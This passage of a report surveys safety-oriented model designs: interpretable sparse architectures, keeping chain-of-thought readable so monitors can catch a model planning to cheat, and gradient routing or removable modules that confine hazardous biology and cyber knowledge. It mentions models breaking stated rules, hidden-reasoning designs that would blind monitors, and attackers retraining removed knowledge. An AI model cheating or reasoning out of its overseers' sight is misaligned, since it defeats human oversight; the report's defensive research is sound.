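Madsen and colleagues reply that these tools search for a structure that nothing in ordinary training encourages. They cite findings that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random baselines match trained autoencoders on some tests. Guide Labs sells the alternative, so its account isn't neutral, but the findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe. Finding a feature for deception doesn't prove that all deception passes through it. An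 architecture that guaranteed this would be worth a substantial penalty, but none of the designs above provides that guarantee.

### The best case for interpretable architectures

Weight-sparse models are more promising as research tools than as products. The trick with long lists that worked on a sparse model also worked on ordinary ones, which suggests that both sometimes solve a problem in the same way. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, so that researchers know what kinds of circuits to look for in a flagship model. At the penalties they report, a sparse equivalent of one of Tice's $40,000 models would cost $4 million to $40 million. A large developer could afford that, but the team would still need to find a way to keep bigger models interpretable.

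They also tested a more direct link, which they call a bridge. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished ordinary one, with small translators between matching layers, so that the two would process text in the same way. They found the signal in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar edit to the signal for how Python lines end had a weaker effect.

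These were four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. A sparse model could also imitate a flagship's behaviour while using a different mechanism, so a bridge would need testing with many such edits. But a developer would not have to change its flagship. The team suggests training a bridge only on text that involves deception, refusals or goal-seeking, which would take much less work than explaining everything the flagship can do. Sparse models can't compete with ordinary models, but bridges would make them useful for inspecting ordinary models after training.

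SoLU provides the strongest argument for using more interpretable architectures in flagship models themselves. It shows that two networks can perform almost equally well even when one has many more neurons that people can interpret. Developers already change their architectures to save compute, and they could use interpretability to choose between designs that need about the same amount. Gao and colleagues are hopeful about weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models because mixture-of-experts designs already run well on existing chips.

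### When safety means keeping the old architecture

Before answering a hard question, current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which they read as they continue. A person or another model can read these steps too, and may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Developers get this safety advantage without having to add it.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't tie the reasons a model writes to the calculation that produced its answer. In the shipping experiment described earlier, a model sometimes quoted the charter and then broke it. But when a task is too long to finish in one pass, a model has to store partial results somewhere, and in today's standard designs it does so mainly in the written text.

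A new architecture could remove that need by letting the model pass its internal signals from one step to the next without turning them into words. These signals can carry much more information: a token from a vocabulary of 256,128 holds at most 18 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536. The model might reason better or with less compute, but anyone monitoring it would have far less to read.

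Here the obstacles to changing pretraining help safety, because the safe choice is to keep the existing architecture. A developer needs no trial run or new software to keep its models writing out their reasoning. That choice is harder when the alternative saves money. If a hidden-reasoning design cut the compute for a flagship run by 10%, the scaling ladder would measure the saving but not the loss of readable reasoning. Under Reflection's rule, the change would pass unless it harmed stability or another test result. If only one developer refused the change, it would also give up the saving on every later run while its competitors kept theirs.

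A safety team could detect the loss by adding a test to the ladder. The team would give each model tasks on which it could cheat, then measure how often a monitor that reads only the written reasoning catches the cheating. It would have to run the test on the ladder's larger models, and again after reinforcement learning, before the next flagship's design is final.

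## Modular models that confine dangerous knowledge

Researchers who work on knowledge localisation also want structure inside the network, but they only need to know where one kind of knowledge is stored. A developer trains one model on everything, including virology, in a way that concentrates the virology knowledge in weights the developer can switch off. A vetted biosecurity laboratory gets the full model, and everyone else gets the model without those weights.

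Filtering can produce the same range of models only if the developer repeats the pretraining run for each one. The forum post *gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that the number of runs doubles with each new subject. Four sensitive subjects would require 2⁴ = 16 runs, which would cost $4.8 billion at the $300 million per run imagined earlier.

Developers instead train one model and put safeguards around it. According to Toohey's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (2026), classifiers on Claude Fable 5 send questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this affects less than 5% of sessions and admits that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests, so a student with an innocent question about cells may get the weaker model. With a removable module, the student could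 stay on Fable and lose only the sensitive biology. A jailbreak also couldn't reach the knowledge in a module that had been removed.

### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every passage can change every parameter. The size of each adjustment depends on the parameter's gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in it. Gradient routing multiplies the adjustment by a mask. In its simplest form,

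change in θ = −η × m(θ, x) × ∂L/∂θ

where θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate and x is the text. The mask m is 1 if this text may change this parameter and 0 if it may not.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used the method to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories:

1. They labelled every story that contained "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about 20% of the text.
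2. They added extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
3. They trained the model from scratch on all the stories. For chosen tokens in the labelled stories, they cut the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so the new neurons did most of the learning.
4. They deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

A developer who could label dangerous text perfectly could delete it, so the case for routing depends on how well it works with imperfect labels. In another experiment, the team sent everything a model learned from the token "California" to a single number in its internal signal. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had not routed those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen weights hold useful features, the model also uses them on related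 text, so it is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere.

Absorption helped in the story experiment. When the team labelled only some of the tree stories, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of trees than filtering did. When every tree story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

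The damage was larger in a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen weights raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. At the illustrative exponent of 0.05, the 0.03 increase corresponds to a compute penalty of a factor of about 1.24.

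### Masking with fewer side effects

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to reduce this damage with a version called selective gradient masking, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Cloud's team had blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which disturbed the weights in earlier layers. Shilov's team calculated every adjustment normally and then discarded the unwanted ones.

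The team reserved a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the dangerous subject. Text that a classifier confidently labeled as dangerous changed only the reserved weights. For some of the safe text, the team set the reserved weights to zero while the model processed it, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other text trained the whole model as usual.

#### Tolerance of missing labels

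To test this, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The leakage from the removal method shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

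However, the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage repeatedly, perhaps because it uses unusual terms, and the reserved weights may then never learn anything similar enough to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors among their open questions.

#### The price in other subjects

The larger experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much of its training compute each model effectively lost on each subject, compared with a model trained on everything. A loss of 99% means the model does no better on that subject than a model trained on everything with 1% of the compute.

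| Test text | Gradient masking | Filter for biology | Filter for biology and related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | About 95% | About 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | 10% gain | 15% gain |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the freed compute went to training on other articles. Recovering masking's 5% loss (the paper also gives 6%) would take about 1.05 times the compute, which many developers could accept. Recovering the 38% loss in neighbouring sciences would take about 1.6 times the compute, which is harder to accept. The narrow filter caused a much smaller loss in those sciences and still removed most of the biology.

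Masking held up well against an attacker trying to restore the removed knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, equal to about two-thirds of the biology text in the pretraining run. A model trained with the broader filter also needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, a post-training method that corrupts a finished model's processing of a subject, needed only 13 million.

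Even before the team removed anything, the full masked model had lost 85% of its effective compute on biology, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. A trusted laboratory would have little use for such a model. Looser settings cut that loss to 30%, but the reduced model then kept biology knowledge worth 12% of the compute, compared with 5% after filtering. The developer therefore has to choose how much biology to leave in the reduced model in exchange for a stronger full one.

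### Several modules in one model

Roland and colleagues, at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic, designed their method for this trade-off. Each feed-forward layer has one large core and a small module for each sensitive subject, and the layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i × E_i(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always updates the virology module. In the main experiment, it updated the general weights only half the time, so the core could still learn some ordinary science from it. The team also switched on a random module for a fifth of the general text, to get the core used to working with or without one.

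The main model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. By switching modules on and off, Roland and colleagues matched five separately filtered models using the compute of one training run. The modules also worked when all were on, although the team had never trained them that way, so one run could supply all 16 combinations.

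A modular model saves money only if the developer would otherwise train several filtered flagship models. It costs more than one ordinary model with a set of classifiers.

With labels on only half the text, the reduced model predicted the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. A model trained on filtered text did as well as one trained with 85%. Both figures probably overstate how much dangerous knowledge the models retained, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general English.

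#### A simpler rival

The team also compared the modules with a method that would be easier to adopt. Like O'Brien's proposal for registered scientists, it starts from a filtered base model, but it teaches each removed subject to a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, instead of to a whole copy of the model. In the main experiment, this method did about as well as the modules, and it doesn't require changes to the pretraining software.

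The adapters did worse when several were on at once, and unlabelled dangerous text ended up in the base model. Roland's team warns that its test used little text on each subject, which favors small adapters. But for a developer that already filters its data and has one group of trusted customers, an adapter looks like the more practical starting point.

### Modular designs built for other reasons

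Other researchers have divided models by subject without trying to remove dangerous knowledge. DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each subject its own expert in every layer and uses only that expert on the subject's text. In Cloud's experiment, deleting the DEMix expert for tree stories improved the model's predictions of those stories unless all of them were labelled. The remaining expert had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories.

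DEMix also did badly in Roland's test on children's stories, where it predicted general text only as well as an ordinary model a quarter of the way through training. Each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the data. The newer designs have a large shared core to avoid this duplication.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a much larger modular model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), intended for organisations that can't pool their data. Ai2 starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner takes a copy and continues pretraining it on 50 billion tokens of private text. Ai2 then combines the results as experts in one model. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time.

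In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across eight tests. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model averaged 46.3 with the same compute, which was enough to train on only half the data. With twice the compute and all the data, the ordinary model averaged 51.5. Modularity seems practical at a few billion parameters, though a developer with enough compute would do better by training on all the data together. These scores don't measure how much knowledge of a subject the model loses when its expert is removed.

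### Choosing the modules in advance

Before the training run starts, a developer has to decide which subjects get their own module. If it reserves one for virology and later decides that it should have restricted cybersecurity too, the cybersecurity knowledge is already spread through the general weights. Choosing too many subjects is a smaller problem, because the developer can leave a module on for everyone. This is an advantage over filtering, where a developer that removes too much has to train on the missing text later. In Roland's story experiment, going from 4 modules to 20 hardly changed the model's general ability, so a cautious developer could reserve many modules.

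*EMO* (2026) avoids subject labels, which can be ambiguous and hard to obtain, and instead makes all the tokens in a document share a small group of experts, so that groups specialise on their own. This is convenient for running part of a model with fewer computing resources, but nothing guarantees that a group will contain all of the model's virology knowledge and little else.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, so a developer could use its method, REX, without waiting for a new training run. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them. But the knowledge is initially spread across the original experts, and REX needs a light application of RMU, an unlearning method, to deal with what remains after the deletion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,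 Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. RMU could likewise be hiding the remaining knowledge rather than removing it.

### Knowledge that spreads

Even with a module in place from the start, some knowledge ends up outside it. According to the forum post, a module that is too small will force the model to store part of the subject elsewhere. The general weights also need some updates from the sensitive text, or the full model gets worse. When Roland's team let the story topics update the general weights every time instead of never, the full model improved on those topics, but the reduced model also kept more knowledge of them.

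Where dangerous and useful abilities are entangled, Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could at least target a narrower set of abilities than filtering, and so lose less of the useful biology for the same protection. Shilov's Wikipedia results don't yet support this, because knowledge of medicine and chemistry also suffered. A reduced model can also use dangerous information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models.

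### Changes to the training loop

Data filtering ends before training begins, while gradient routing acts at every training step. Each module in Roland's model has its own optimiser, and the software has to track which weights each piece of text may change.

The team ran into the kind of fault that worries pretraining engineers. To save memory, training software often splits a large batch into pieces and adds up their adjustments before applying them. When one piece was virology and the next was general text, the software mixed their adjustments, which diluted what the virology module learned. At 200 million parameters, keeping these adjustments separate raised the modular model's score from 0.75 to 1.11 on the subjects it was meant to retain, where an ordinary model scores 1.

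Roland and colleagues used corrected software for the 5-billion-parameter run but not for the smaller modular runs, which they believe explains an odd jump in their results at that size. They say that using their method in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

### How far the tests have gone

| Work | Largest model pretrained with routing | Approximate compute penalty on general text | Extra cost on a $300 million run |
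|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 700 million parameters | 1.24 | $73 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 1.05 to 1.06 | $16 million to $19 million |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 1.01 to 1.04, measured at 200 million and 400 million | $3 million to $13 million |

The penalties were measured in different ways and on different data, so the apparent improvement is only suggestive. Roland's team also ran each of its two largest model sizes only once. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar method that, according to Roland's team, isolates many individual facts at a single model size.

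Tests on larger models have avoided pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, and describes these as the largest gradient routing experiments so far. But the experiments route learning into adapters on a frozen model, and they target bad behaviour that a monitor misses. As with midtraining, researchers have found it easier to test the idea after the base model is finished.

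Nobody has shown how full post-training affects a modular model. Reinforcement learning on biology tasks could put some of the confined knowledge into the general weights. A developer offering all 16 combinations would also have to check that each one behaves safely, which would offset some of the savings.

The attacks have also been mild. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, said in a press release (AE Studio, 2026) that the removal "held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in". Those attackers used about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien's team used 305 million against its filtered models. According to Roland's paper, a better-equipped attacker would probably recover some of the knowledge.

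No developer has publicly reported using removable modules in a flagship model. Anthropic comes closest, since it co-wrote the research and supplied compute, but the July 2026 announcement says the method "has not been applied to production models at Anthropic". Later that month, Dario Amodei named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. However, an open-weight developer that plans to publish only the reduced model could filter its data instead. Modules become worth the extra work if the developer also wants to sell the full version or can't label the dangerous text reliably.
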